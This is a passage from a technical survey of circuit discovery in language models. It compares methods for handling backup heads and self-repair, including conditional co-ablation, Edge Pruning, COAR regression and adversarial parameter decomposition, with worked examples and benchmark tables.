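damage = lost direct contribution − released suppression − backup response − normalisation

The backup response is the net change in the contributions of all remaining heads and MLPs, except the heads that suppress copied names. After ten heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, the model recovered 0.97 logits. The backup response accounted for 0.51 of this and weaker suppression of copied names for 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

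They also compared six Pythia models after removing a similar contribution from each. To see how much the heads' reactions to the removal mattered, they reran the ablated models with the heads that had compensated most fixed at their outputs from the intact model. In a final run, they also fixed the suppressing heads. The table gives the results in logits.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Damage | Damage with backups held fixed | Damage with backups and suppressing heads held fixed |
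|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models did slightly better without the heads. The 12B model lost about two thirds of the removed contribution, so plain ablation gave a much better idea of what its heads were doing.

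The main reason is that the larger models had less suppression to release. Suppressing heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model. The backups were still active at 12B, since holding them fixed added 0.30 to the damage. They were also harder to list in the 12B model, where Gupta and colleagues needed 34 heads to cover 90% of the positive response, compared with only one in the 1B model.

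This comparison covers one task and one trained model of each size, and the trend is uneven. Still, the comparison suggests that results about self-repair in GPT-2 small may not apply to larger models.

### A score for dormant backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation*, by Gong, Lu and colleagues, introduces a score for finding dormant backups. The researcher supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers. The method then ablates every other head u twice, once with S present and once with S removed, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows:

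score(u) = E(z_S − z_{S and u}) − E(z − z_u)

Here z stands for the logits of the intact model, and the subscripts show what has been removed. E measures the size of a change v in the logits:

E(v) = average over prompts of Σᵢ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

The intact model gives token i the probability pᵢ, and v̄ is the average change weighted by these probabilities. E is therefore a variance, and it ignores any change that shifts all logits equally. Changes to high-probability tokens count the most. Calculating E doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it works on unlabelled prompts.

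Subtracting the second term removes the importance that a head already had. In the constructed backup pair, b's effect on the metric grows from 0 to 2.0 when a is removed. With a larger primary set S, the change in u's effect on the logits equals the sum of all interactions that involve u and at least one member of S. Two ablations per head give this total without measuring each interaction separately. For the 141 heads other than the name movers, the method takes 283 ablated runs over the prompts.

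Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are impossible to find from ordinary scores. Their proof uses a model with a potential backup b and an irrelevant component n:

logits = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

The vector w is the push towards the right answer. The primary set supplies q, which is 1 when the set is present and 0 when it is removed. The outputs of b and n are each 1, and ablation sets them to 0. The output of n doesn't appear in the formula.

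While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so ablating b changes nothing and the gradient with respect to b is 0. The same is true of n. Because b and n have identical outputs, gradients and single effects, any score based on these measurements is the same for both. Once q is 0, the bracket equals b. Ablating b then removes the whole push towards the answer, while ablating n still does nothing.

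The proof doesn't cover other kinds of evidence from the intact model, such as attention patterns. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by how strongly they attend to "Mary" from the last position finds the documented backups slightly better than conditional co-ablation does. But this works only because the researcher already knows how a name mover behaves.

### The backups in GPT-2 small

The eight documented backups show that ablating components separately can be misleading. Gong and colleagues used zero ablation on their own IOI prompts, where the intact model's logit difference averaged 2.57.

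| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads together does 1.9 times the damage that their individual effects would suggest. A logit difference of 1.27 still remains, so these heads can't be the whole explanation.

In the intact model, the name movers made a direct contribution of 2.52. After their removal, the backups' combined direct contribution rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68. The contribution of all the other heads rose by 1.16, from −0.77 to +0.39, so the documented backups supplied only about half of the compensation from heads. Part of the other half probably came from weaker suppression by the negative name movers, which are among the other heads.

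Gong and colleagues tested how well their score separated the eight backups from the other 133 heads. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a random backup ranks above a random other head. They repeated the comparison with two gradient methods in place of actual ablation.

| Measure of a head's effect | Intact model | After removing the name movers | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
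| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the intact and damaged models, since all three measures work well with that comparison. Scores from the damaged model alone work less well because they don't distinguish backup heads from heads that were already important before the damage.

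A version of EAP-IG that changed one attention layer at a time reached only 0.581 on the intact model. The usual version, which blends the whole input, might have done better.

The result is also weaker in practice than an AUC of 0.941 suggests. Only four of the eight documented backups were among the method's top eight heads, and about six were in the top 20. The list of documented backups may be incomplete, so some of the other high-ranked heads could also be backups.

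Two checks support the score. When Gong and colleagues supplied the wrong three heads, matched to the name movers for damage, output disturbance and depth, the average AUC fell to 0.40, so the score doesn't pick out the same heads after just any disturbance. Keeping the normalisation fixed raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983, so rescaling didn't produce the result.

The test is partly circular because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing anything, choosing heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little directly. The score recovered these five heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation. Three of the five were on the original list, so this check isn't fully independent, but it rules out the simplest form of the circularity objection.

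### The freezing test and the completed circuit

Ranking the right heads highly doesn't prove that they compensate for the missing name movers. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and then froze the suspected backups, fixing their outputs at the values from the intact model. Freezing removes a head's reaction to the damage but keeps its normal contribution. If a head contributes 0.1 normally and 0.3 after the name movers are gone, freezing it removes 0.2 of that contribution and ablating it removes all 0.3.

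They also tested whether adding the suspected backups made the circuit more complete. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion covers every subset of a circuit, but this test used only one, the three name movers. Incompleteness here is the difference between how much the full model loses when the name movers are removed and how much the circuit loses. It was 0.47 before any heads were added.

A third test removed the name movers together with either the suspected backups or the documented backups, and compared the two results on each prompt. The table compares different ways of choosing eight heads.

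| Heads chosen by | Documented backups among them | Logit difference lost by freezing them | Incompleteness after adding them | Average gap from removing the documented backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional co-ablation | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Ablation effect after removal only | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Co-activation with the name movers | 3 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop, intact model | 0 | 1.36 | 0.31 | 2.70 |
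| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 |
| Published list of backups | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 |

The heads chosen by conditional co-ablation clearly take part in the repair, since freezing them lowers performance by 0.90. But the freezing test can't identify backups by itself. Freezing the heads chosen by AtP\* lowered performance even more, though none of them are documented backups. Freezing a suppressing head would also lower performance, because the head would keep subtracting as if the name movers were still there.

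Incompleteness has the opposite problem. The lowest value, 0.18, came from a simpler method that ranks heads only by their effect after the removal. Freezing those heads made almost no difference, and removing them matched the effect of removing the documented backups less closely than removing random heads did. A circuit's performance can evidently drop by the right amount when the name movers are removed, even if the added heads aren't the ones that compensate in the model.

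Conditional co-ablation is the only method in the table that does reasonably well on all three tests. Its average gap from the documented backups is 0.99, which is large when the intact logit difference is 2.57, and random heads aren't much worse at 1.24. Gong and colleagues nevertheless describe the match as close. The match is better for the output probabilities as a whole.

### Does it work elsewhere?

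The method needs a primary set to start from, but the set can be incomplete. A single name mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94. Including wrong heads does more harm than leaving out right ones, as adding four heads from outside the circuit lowered the AUC to 0.74. A researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour would have to find most of the main circuit first, and wouldn't have a list of known backups to check the results against.

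Gong and colleagues also compared the score with each head's actual repair, measured by freezing one head at a time. They tested four primary sets in GPT-2 small, each with three forms of prompt. The two rankings were positively correlated in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. Even for the name movers it was about 0.20. Most heads probably repair very little, so their order may be largely noise. The score also measures only the size of an effect, so a head scores the same whether it becomes more harmful or more helpful by a given amount.

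In eight other models, they used the four strongest induction heads as the primary set and looked for ten more heads whose removal would add to the damage. Removing the chosen heads did more damage than removing random ones in every model. Averaged over model families, it did 6.7 times as much damage, but removing heads chosen by AtP\* on the intact model did 6.9 times as much. Rushing and Nanda had noticed informally that induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. If so, this test may contain few dormant backups to find, and good results on it would be weak evidence that the method serves its main purpose.

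### Heads that are active together

Co-activation is a way to look for related heads without removing any first. The version in the table ranks heads by how closely their output size tracks that of the name movers across prompts. It found the documented backups with an AUC of 0.93, almost as high as conditional co-ablation's.

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) finds groups of related heads without starting from a primary set. For each input, Xu records every head's largest attention weight and marks the head as "focused" if that weight is above the head's own median. A statistical model then estimates how well each head's state predicts every other's, and a clustering algorithm groups strongly linked heads. Xu still uses existing labels of the heads' functions to choose among these groups.

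Xu treats a group of heads as only a candidate circuit until an ablation test shows that removing it does more damage than removing random sets of the same number of heads. Groups from two ordinary models of about a billion parameters, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, passed this test on both artificial sequences and natural text. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, the grouping was statistically well above chance, but removing the group improved the model's predictions.

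Some of the passes are weak. The clearest example is from OLMo 1B, where removing five heads raised the loss (the penalty for giving the correct token a low probability) from 9.5 to 11.3. But the intact model could hardly do the task, getting only 1% of these sequences right. Results also varied widely among five random sets of heads from the same layer.

In Pythia 1B, removing a group of components lowered the target token's logit by 52.5 standard deviations relative to random sets, but raised the loss by only about 2 standard deviations. Xu suggests that later components partly reconstructed what the group had provided. Alternatively, all the logits could have fallen by the same amount, which would lower the target's logit without affecting the loss. Freezing the later heads, as Gong and colleagues did, would help distinguish between these explanations.

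Measuring co-activation takes little compute and gives a shortlist of heads, but it can't show what each head does, because backups, partners and suppressors may all be active on the same inputs as the name movers.

### Does a backup belong to the circuit?

If a circuit is meant to explain how the intact model produces its answers, there is a good case for leaving out dormant backups. A head that contributes nothing on these prompts isn't part of how the model answers them, even if it would compensate for an ablation. McGrath and colleagues point out that such ablations never occur in normal use. Rushing and Nanda add that ablation can push a model into internal states that no input would produce, so some self-repair may be a side effect of the experiment.

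Philosophers have a similar problem with ordinary causes. If one person's stone breaks a window just before another's would have, the first throw caused the damage, although the window would have broken anyway. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the theory of actual causality, which deals with such cases, might help decide which component is responsible for an output. On this view, the name movers produce the answer even though the model can also produce it without them.

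Wang and colleagues included backup components in the IOI circuit because a complete circuit should respond as the model does when components are removed. Anyone who wants to disable a behaviour also needs to know about its backups, since removing only the active components may leave the behaviour almost intact.

The IOI backups are also partly active in the intact model. Together they contributed 0.57 to the logit difference, and removing all eight lowered it by 0.30, about as much as removing the three name movers did. Ablating each group separately therefore wouldn't show which is primary and which is backup. That distinction is based on their direct contributions and on how each group changes when the other is removed.

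Rushing and Nanda also report that the backup heads sometimes move names on more general text, even when nothing is ablated. When the backup heads were given the input that the name movers normally receive, they started moving names too. One explanation is that both groups respond to the same signal, and the earlier heads usually act on it first and remove the need for the later ones. If so, "backup" describes a head's role on IOI prompts rather than a special kind of head.

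These heads therefore belong in a general account of how GPT-2 small moves names. An account of how it answers ordinary IOI prompts can omit any of these heads that contribute almost nothing on those prompts, but it then shouldn't be used to predict what happens when the name movers are removed.

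## Choosing components together instead of one at a time

Conditional co-ablation needs an initial primary set. Researchers can instead judge whole sets of components from the start, so that a component's value depends on which others are present. They can do this without changing the model's weights by learning which edges to keep, fitting a regression to many random ablations, or splitting the weights into parts that they can switch off in any combination.

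### Learning which edges to keep

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give every edge a mask z between 0 and 1. An edge with z = 1 carries its normal signal, an edge with z = 0 carries its signal from a corrupted prompt, and values in between mix the two. If yⱼ and ỹⱼ are component j's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, a later component i receives:

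input to i = Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ]

The model's weights stay frozen. Gradient descent adjusts only the masks, to minimise:

loss = KL(full model, circuit) + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

The KL divergence measures how much the circuit's output probabilities differ from the full model's, and is 0 if the two are identical. The other terms make up the sparsity penalty, where s is the fraction of edges removed so far and t is a target that rises during training. Training also increases λ₁ and λ₂ while the circuit is still too large.

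Masks with values between 0 and 1 could leave thousands of edges only partly removed, so Edge Pruning draws each mask at random at every step and learns the distribution it comes from. The draws range from −0.1 to 1.1, and the method clips them to between 0 and 1, which makes many masks exactly 0 or 1. After training, Bhaskar and colleagues round the masks, typically keeping edges with values above 0.5 and removing the rest.

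A component with a low score can still belong in the circuit. Suppose the metric is M = a × min(1, b + c), where all three components are 1 when intact. Ablating b or c alone doesn't change M, so each has a single effect of 0 and a gradient of 0. Their masks also start with a gradient of 0 from M, so the sparsity penalty lowers both. Once b and c add up to less than 1, lowering either one further reduces M. The loss then depends on both, so training can keep one of them.

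The random draws make it better to keep one edge fully open than two half open, since two masks that each average 0.5 will often add up to less than 1. Favoring fully open edges also makes rounding safer. Three redundant edges with masks of 1/3 could together have the same effect as one fully open edge, but rounding would remove all three.

The method's main weakness, shared with other searches for a small sufficient circuit, is that it tends to leave out backups. In the same example, keeping only one of b and c lowers the sparsity penalty. Bhaskar and colleagues found that the size and faithfulness of their circuits were consistent across random starting masks, but the circuits may still have contained different edges.

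"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" compares Edge Pruning with EAP and with ACDC, the search algorithm by Conmy and colleagues. ACDC tries removing one edge at a time and keeps the removal if the metric barely changes, so it tests each edge without the ones it has already removed. The table gives results for IOI in GPT-2 small on a separate set of test prompts, with 96.6% of edges removed.

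| Method | KL, 200 training prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 training prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

For comparison, choosing randomly between the two names would give a KL divergence of about 0.69. Edge Pruning's advantage was smaller on simpler tasks, such as a version of IOI with only one sentence template.

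Edge Pruning also scales to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges, although this took 32 high-end GPUs. It needs more memory than EAP because it must store each component's output separately instead of adding the outputs together. On a task about evaluating logical expressions, a circuit of 1,041 edges was 79.25% accurate, compared with 82% for the full model. Despite their similar accuracy, the circuit and the full model gave the same answer on only 90% of prompts.

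### Learned masks against EAP-IG

EAP is a weak baseline, so comparisons that include nothing stronger are weak evidence. *IBCircuit* (2026), which learns masks with a different objective, reports better small circuits on IOI than ACDC and EAP. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) concludes more generally that methods which optimise edges jointly tend to outperform heuristic ones. The results are less clear in comparisons with EAP-IG.

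Both scores in MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, come from the faithfulness curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better. The original benchmark included uniform gradient sampling, a mask-learning method by Li and Janson. This method matched EAP-IG's CMD of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, its CMD was slightly worse than EAP-IG's on IOI (0.03 against 0.02) and much worse on multiple-choice questions (0.20 against 0.08). It needed too much memory to run on the larger models.

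In a later competition on the benchmark, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*) set Edge Pruning's initial masks from EAP-IG scores and then trained them for 1,000 steps. The table shows their results on the private test set.

| Task and model | CMD, EAP-IG | CMD, Edge Pruning | CPR, EAP-IG | CPR, Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.89 | 2.37 |
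| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.73 | 1.71 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 1.15 | 1.16 |

Edge Pruning's higher average CPR comes almost entirely from one task in one model. Its tuning may explain why it improved CPR but not CMD. Mondorf and colleagues chose settings that minimised CMD − CPR. Since CPR varies by tenths and CMD by hundredths, this objective mostly rewards circuits that outperform the full model. Their best entry averaged Edge Pruning's edge scores with those from three versions of EAP, which raised the average CPR to 1.83 and matched EAP-IG's average CMD of 0.03.

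The small differences in CMD are also uncertain. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists EAP-IG's distances as 0.03, 0.02 and 0.08. These match its published scores on the public test set and would put the two methods about level.

CMD is also insensitive to how well very small circuits perform. It measures an area over all circuit sizes from 0 to 100% of the edges, so circuits with less than 1% of the edges can add only about 0.01 to the distance, even if they recover nothing. Joint selection seems to help most at these small sizes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that, at the circuit size ACDC selected, EAP-IG's circuits reached only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger Pythia models tested, compared with 79–99% for ACDC's. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges for comparable faithfulness. ACDC accounts for earlier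 removals, although it doesn't learn a mask.

Better attribution scores and better use of them have also improved benchmark results without learned masks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that RelP is the best attribution method on MIB. RelP replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear ones when computing gradients, and needs only one backward pass. In the competition, another team kept EAP-IG's scores but discarded edges whose effects changed sign between samples of the data, then chose the circuit by integer linear programming instead of adding edges greedily. Arad and colleagues report that this gave especially good CMD scores, although it did much worse than EAP-IG on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B (0.45 against EAP-IG's 0.14).

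EAP-IG is still a reasonable first choice, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for finding circuits, recommends it as the default. Learned masks are worth the extra compute when the aim is a very small circuit. Researchers can also combine attribution with learned masks. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) uses EAP to discard low-scoring edges before running Edge Pruning. The initial cutoff has to be lenient, because a learned mask can't recover an edge that has been discarded. A stricter cutoff might lose components such as the S-inhibition heads in IOI, an example the paper gives.

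### A circuit selected for one ablation

A learned mask can also overfit to the ablation used in training. Bhaskar and colleagues tested their GPT-2 circuits on new prompts, but with the same type of replacement signal as in training. MIB likewise uses signals from contrasting prompts in its tests. The choice of ablation strongly affects the attribution methods. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when its scores assumed the same ablation as the test, but 0.29 when they assumed mean ablation.

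*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits whose logits stay within a set distance of the full model's under zero or mean ablation. It then uses a verification program to check whether the same limit holds for every replacement value in a continuous range. The circuits often failed this check. When the search required circuits to pass it, all of the resulting circuits were robust across the range and about the same size as the others. Verification takes much more compute, and its guarantee covers only the chosen range.

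### Regression on random ablations

Learned masks search for one good set. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, instead try to predict what happens when one ablates any set. Their method, COAR, has two steps. It first ablates many random subsets of components and records the output for a given input each time. It then fits a linear regression:

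predicted output = b + sum of wᵢ over the components that are still present

The coefficient wᵢ is the attribution score of component i. It estimates how much the output falls when i is removed, averaged over the random subsets that might be missing at the same time. If each component is ablated independently with probability α, then with unlimited data the coefficient for a component a is:

w(a) = D(a) + α × (sum of a's pairwise interactions) + α² × (sum of its three-way interactions) + …

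The regression therefore includes interactions that single ablation misses, but gives them little weight when α is small. In the constructed backup pair, the single effects were 0.2 and 0 and the interaction was 2.0. With α = 0.1, the coefficients are 0.4 and 0.2, so the dormant backup is no longer scored at zero. But the coefficients add up to a predicted joint effect of only 0.6, and the true effect is 2.2. For the chain, both coefficients are 2.16, which predicts a joint effect of 4.32 when the true effect is 2.4.

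A linear fit averages over the interactions between components, so it doesn't show which ones depend on each other. Raising α to ½ would make the coefficients of all three constructed pairs equal to their Shapley values, which barely distinguish the pairs. Ablating half of a network at random would also usually destroy the behaviour.

Shah and colleagues tested COAR on three image classifiers, two ResNets and a vision transformer. The components were convolutional filters in the ResNets and rows of weight matrices in the transformer, and they ablated a component by setting its weights to zero. They measured the model's output as the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. The table shows the correlation between the results predicted by different scores and the actual results of new random ablations, averaged over test images.

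| | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 2,306 | 22,720 | 82,944 |
| Random subsets used for fitting | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Fraction ablated in fitting | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| **New subsets, same fraction** | | | |
| COAR | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Single ablation | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Gradient × parameter | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| **New subsets, larger fraction** | 15% | 10% | 10% |
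| COAR | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Single ablation | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.39 |

COAR predicts joint ablations better than single-component effects do, and its advantage remains when more components are ablated in testing than in fitting. This is good evidence that COAR captures something about how components behave when others are missing. But a correlation of 0.75 still leaves about 44% of the variation unexplained, and accuracy drops as the ablated fraction increases. A sufficiency test might ablate 95% of the network or more, a far larger extrapolation than any in the table.

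Random subsets can miss backup heads here, as they can in completeness tests. If COAR ablated 5% of GPT-2 small's heads at a time, it would remove all three name movers in fewer than 1 in 8,000 subsets, so their backups might get almost no credit.

The regression takes a lot of compute because it has one coefficient per component and needs many ablated runs to estimate them. Shah and colleagues also applied COAR with other ablation methods, fitting new scores for each. This shows that the procedure is flexible, but it doesn't test whether scores fitted with one ablation method predict the results of another.

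### Parts that can be removed in any combination

Masks and regressions take heads, edges or filters as given. Parameter decomposition instead learns the parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from the company Goodfire, splits each weight matrix W into simple matrices that add up to the original:

W = Σ u v^T + Δ

Each term in the sum is a subcomponent, which reads one direction v from its input and writes in one direction u. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact. The method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), extends stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD, 2025).

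A second neural network predicts each subcomponent's importance at each token as a number g between 0 and 1. During training, VPD multiplies every subcomponent by a mask m that can take any value from g to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 therefore always stays fully on, while one with g = 0 should be able to go anywhere from fully off to fully on without changing the output.

Five losses train the subcomponents and the importance predictor together:

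| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the output, as a KL divergence, when the masks are random |
| Adversarial reconstruction | The same changes when gradient ascent has chosen the masks to make them as large as possible |
| Importance | High values of g, so that each input uses few subcomponents |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that are important on many inputs, which discourages merging unrelated functions into one |
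| Remainder | A large Δ |

The adversarial and frequency losses are the main additions to SPD, which uses only random masks.

Requiring the output to survive any combination of ablations is much stricter than requiring a low attribution score. Consider three pairs of parts:

| Pair | Ablate one | Ablate both | Can both be marked unimportant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | No change | No change | Yes |
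| Backups | No change | Large change | No, one must stay on |
| Opposing effects of +1.5 and −1.5 | Large change | No change | No, both must stay on |

Ablating one component at a time would wrongly mark both backups as unimportant. A sufficiency test would make the same mistake with the opposing pair, because it ablates both parts at once. The any-combination rule avoids both mistakes because it covers every subset, including partial ablations. It still doesn't identify every backup. If one of two backups is marked important and always stays on, the other can be ablated freely, and the importance loss favors marking it unimportant.

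Testing every combination is impossible, so the choice between random and adversarial masks matters. Suppose 10,000 unimportant parts each change a logit by 0.001, half upwards and half downwards. Ablating a random half typically changes the logit by about 0.05, because most of the effects cancel. An adversary can lower the logit by 5 by ablating only the 5,000 parts that raise it. Random masks can therefore miss large failures. But an adversary may be too strict, since it can combine many negligible effects into a large one. The Goodfire team accept this and don't consider complete adversarial robustness desirable.

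When VPD was applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 10,000 subcomponents ended up in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token. The original model's loss was 2.71. The loss rose to 2.84 with random masks and to 2.95 when all subcomponents below an importance of 0.1 were removed. The original model had reached a loss of 2.95 after about 11% of its training compute, so the removed subcomponents make a noticeable difference.

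The KL divergence from the original model rose sharply with the length of the adversarial search, from 0.83 after 20 steps to 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. The claim that unimportant parts can be removed in any combination therefore holds only approximately, and fails badly under a long search. These tests also only shrink weights towards zero, so they don't establish robustness to mean or resample ablation.

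Even so, adversarial masks revealed computation that ordinary circuit selection missed. In one experiment, the Goodfire team looked for the subcomponents that predict "her" after "The princess lost". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The team kept the subcomponents fixed and selected two circuits, one using random and adversarial masks and the other by ablating everything outside the circuit.

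| Test | 6 subcomponents, selected by simple ablation | 150 subcomponents, selected with random and adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else ablated | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial masks | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The smaller circuit does very well in the first two tests, and it even predicts "her" when "princess" is replaced with "lady". But it leaves out the subcomponents that suppress other continuations, and an adversary can exploit this by ablating them while keeping the ones that favour a different word. The six subcomponents are sufficient under simple ablation but far from a full account of the prediction. Both circuits also give "her" a higher probability than the full model does in the first two tests, so they don't reproduce its behaviour exactly.

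In a second example, the ordinary sufficiency test, which ablates everything outside the circuit, wrongly suggests that some subcomponents are dispensable. On the prompt "< u , v", the full model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the selected output subcomponents of the second attention layer from the full model lowers this to 0.015. Removing them from the adversarially selected circuit lowers the probability to 0.021 with adversarial masks, but leaves it near 1 when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

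VPD's main limitation is scale. Each decomposition requires training new subcomponents for the whole model and a network to predict their importance, as well as searching for adversarial masks during training. Edge Pruning has worked on a model almost 200 times larger than the one VPD decomposed. VPD's circuits are also harder to read than a short list of heads, since even a four-word context can involve 150 or more subcomponents. The Goodfire team traced the strongest routes through these circuits but did not try to explain every subcomponent.

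## Refitting what remains: which components are then needed

All the tests so far keep the trained weights fixed, so the remaining components still have the weights they learned alongside the removed ones. A joint refit adjusts those weights together to account for the removal. After refitting, a low-ranked component may turn out to be necessary, or a high-ranked one dispensable.

### Need under refit

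Let L(θ, R) be the loss when only the components in a set R are active and the model has parameters θ. (A loss is a metric for which lower is better.) With θ₀ for the original parameters, the frozen effect of a component c in R is:

frozen(c | R) = L(θ₀, R without c) − L(θ₀, R)

When R is the whole network, this is the ordinary single effect. Need under refit compares the best loss that each set can reach:

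need(c | R) = min over θ of L(θ, R without c) − min over θ of L(θ, R)

Both terms involve a refit, because adjusting the parameters may lower the loss even with c present. A value for need means little without the set R and a list of the parameters that were free to change.

If the original parameters already minimise the loss, the need for c in the whole network can't exceed its frozen effect, because refitting can't lower L(θ₀, R) and can only lower the loss without c. If removing a component on its own has a tiny effect, the need for it is also tiny, and it can become important only once other components have been removed. Language models meet this condition only loosely, since their training minimises the loss on all kinds of text rather than on a task like IOI.

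### One large component and ten small ones

We can solve a small example by hand. Let s and n be independent random variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The network should output s. Its largest component supplies x = s + n, the right answer plus noise, and ten small components each supply cᵢ = −n/10. The output is the sum x + c₁ + … + c₁₀. The small components cancel the noise, so the average squared error is 0.

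Ablating one of the small components leaves a tenth of the noise and raises the error to 0.01. Ablating x leaves −n as the output, with an error of 2. (Zero and mean ablation are the same here because every component has mean 0.) Ranking components by the effect of ablating each one alone therefore puts x first and the ten small components tied for last, with scores 200 times lower.

Now let a refit choose a new weight for each retained component's output.

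| Components kept | Error, frozen | Error after refit |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 0 | 0 |
| All except c₁ | 0.01 | 0 |
| All except x | 2 | 1 |
| x alone | 1 | 0.5 |
| x and c₁ | 0.81 | 0 |

With x alone, at weight w, the error is (1 − w)² + w², which has a minimum of 0.5 at w = ½. With x and c₁, the refit multiplies c₁ by 10, which removes the noise and reduces the error to 0. The need for c₁ is therefore 0.5 when x is the only other component. When the other nine small components are also present, the need for c₁ is 0, because increasing each of their weights by a ninth makes up for its removal.

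A circuit consisting of only the top-ranked component therefore still needs one of the ten components at the bottom of the ranking, and any of them would do. The frozen sufficiency test barely shows this, since adding c₁ to x lowers the error only from 1 to 0.81.

A high-ranked component can be unnecessary after refitting. If x is split into two equal halves, each supplying (s + n)/2, ablating one half raises the error by 0.5, which is 50 times as much as ablating a small component. After a refit, the same ablation adds no error, because the other half can double. The two halves rank first and second, but keeping only them leaves an error of 0.5 after refitting, while keeping one half and one small component leaves an error of 0.

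For squared error and a refit of output weights plus a constant, there is an exact formula:

need(c | R) = u × w² × Var(c)

Here w is the weight of component c after refitting R, and u is the share of c's variance that a linear combination of the other retained components can't predict. Replacing c with its mean in the refitted network causes damage of w² × Var(c), and need is this damage multiplied by u. For c₁ alongside x, w is 10, the variance is 0.01 and u is ½, so need is 0.5. For one half of x, u is 0 because the other half predicts it perfectly, so need is 0.

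This suggests a quick way to check a real circuit by regressing each component's output on the outputs of the others. But the formula covers only direct contributions to the model's output, so it doesn't apply to the S-inhibition heads in IOI.

### What may adjust

A component can be necessary under one kind of refit but not under a more flexible one. Suppose x also includes a constant, so that x = s + n + 3, and the network subtracts 3 at the end. The table shows the error after dropping x.

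| What may adjust | Error without x |
|---|---|
| Nothing (zero ablation) | 11 |
| The constant that replaces x | 2 |
| The constant and the weights on the retained outputs | 1 |
| All parameters of the retained components | 0 if one of them can learn to compute s from its input, otherwise 1 |

Of the 11 units of damage under zero ablation, 9 come from the missing constant. One comes from the small components, which now add noise instead of cancelling it. Only the last unit reflects information about s that no other component supplies, and refitting the retained components may recover it.

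**Replacement constants.** The least damaging constant of Li and Janson, which they call optimal ablation, makes the smallest adjustment. For a component c and the task's prompts X, it is:

a\* = the a that minimises the average of loss(M(X) with c's output set to a, M(X))

In this formula, M(X) is the model's output. In practice, Li and Janson start with the component's mean output and improve it by gradient descent. The retained parameters do not change, but inserting a constant vector into the residual stream has the same effect as adding a bias there.

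Li and Janson call the loss of information about the prompt "deletion" and the disruption caused by the inserted value "spoofing". Spoofing makes later components compute as if the prompt were different or puts them in a state that no training input produced.

The optimal constant does the least damage of any replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt. This includes random replacements, because their expected damage is an average over the constants they draw, and that average can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. Some spoofing may remain even under optimal ablation, because every possible constant may pass some information to later components.

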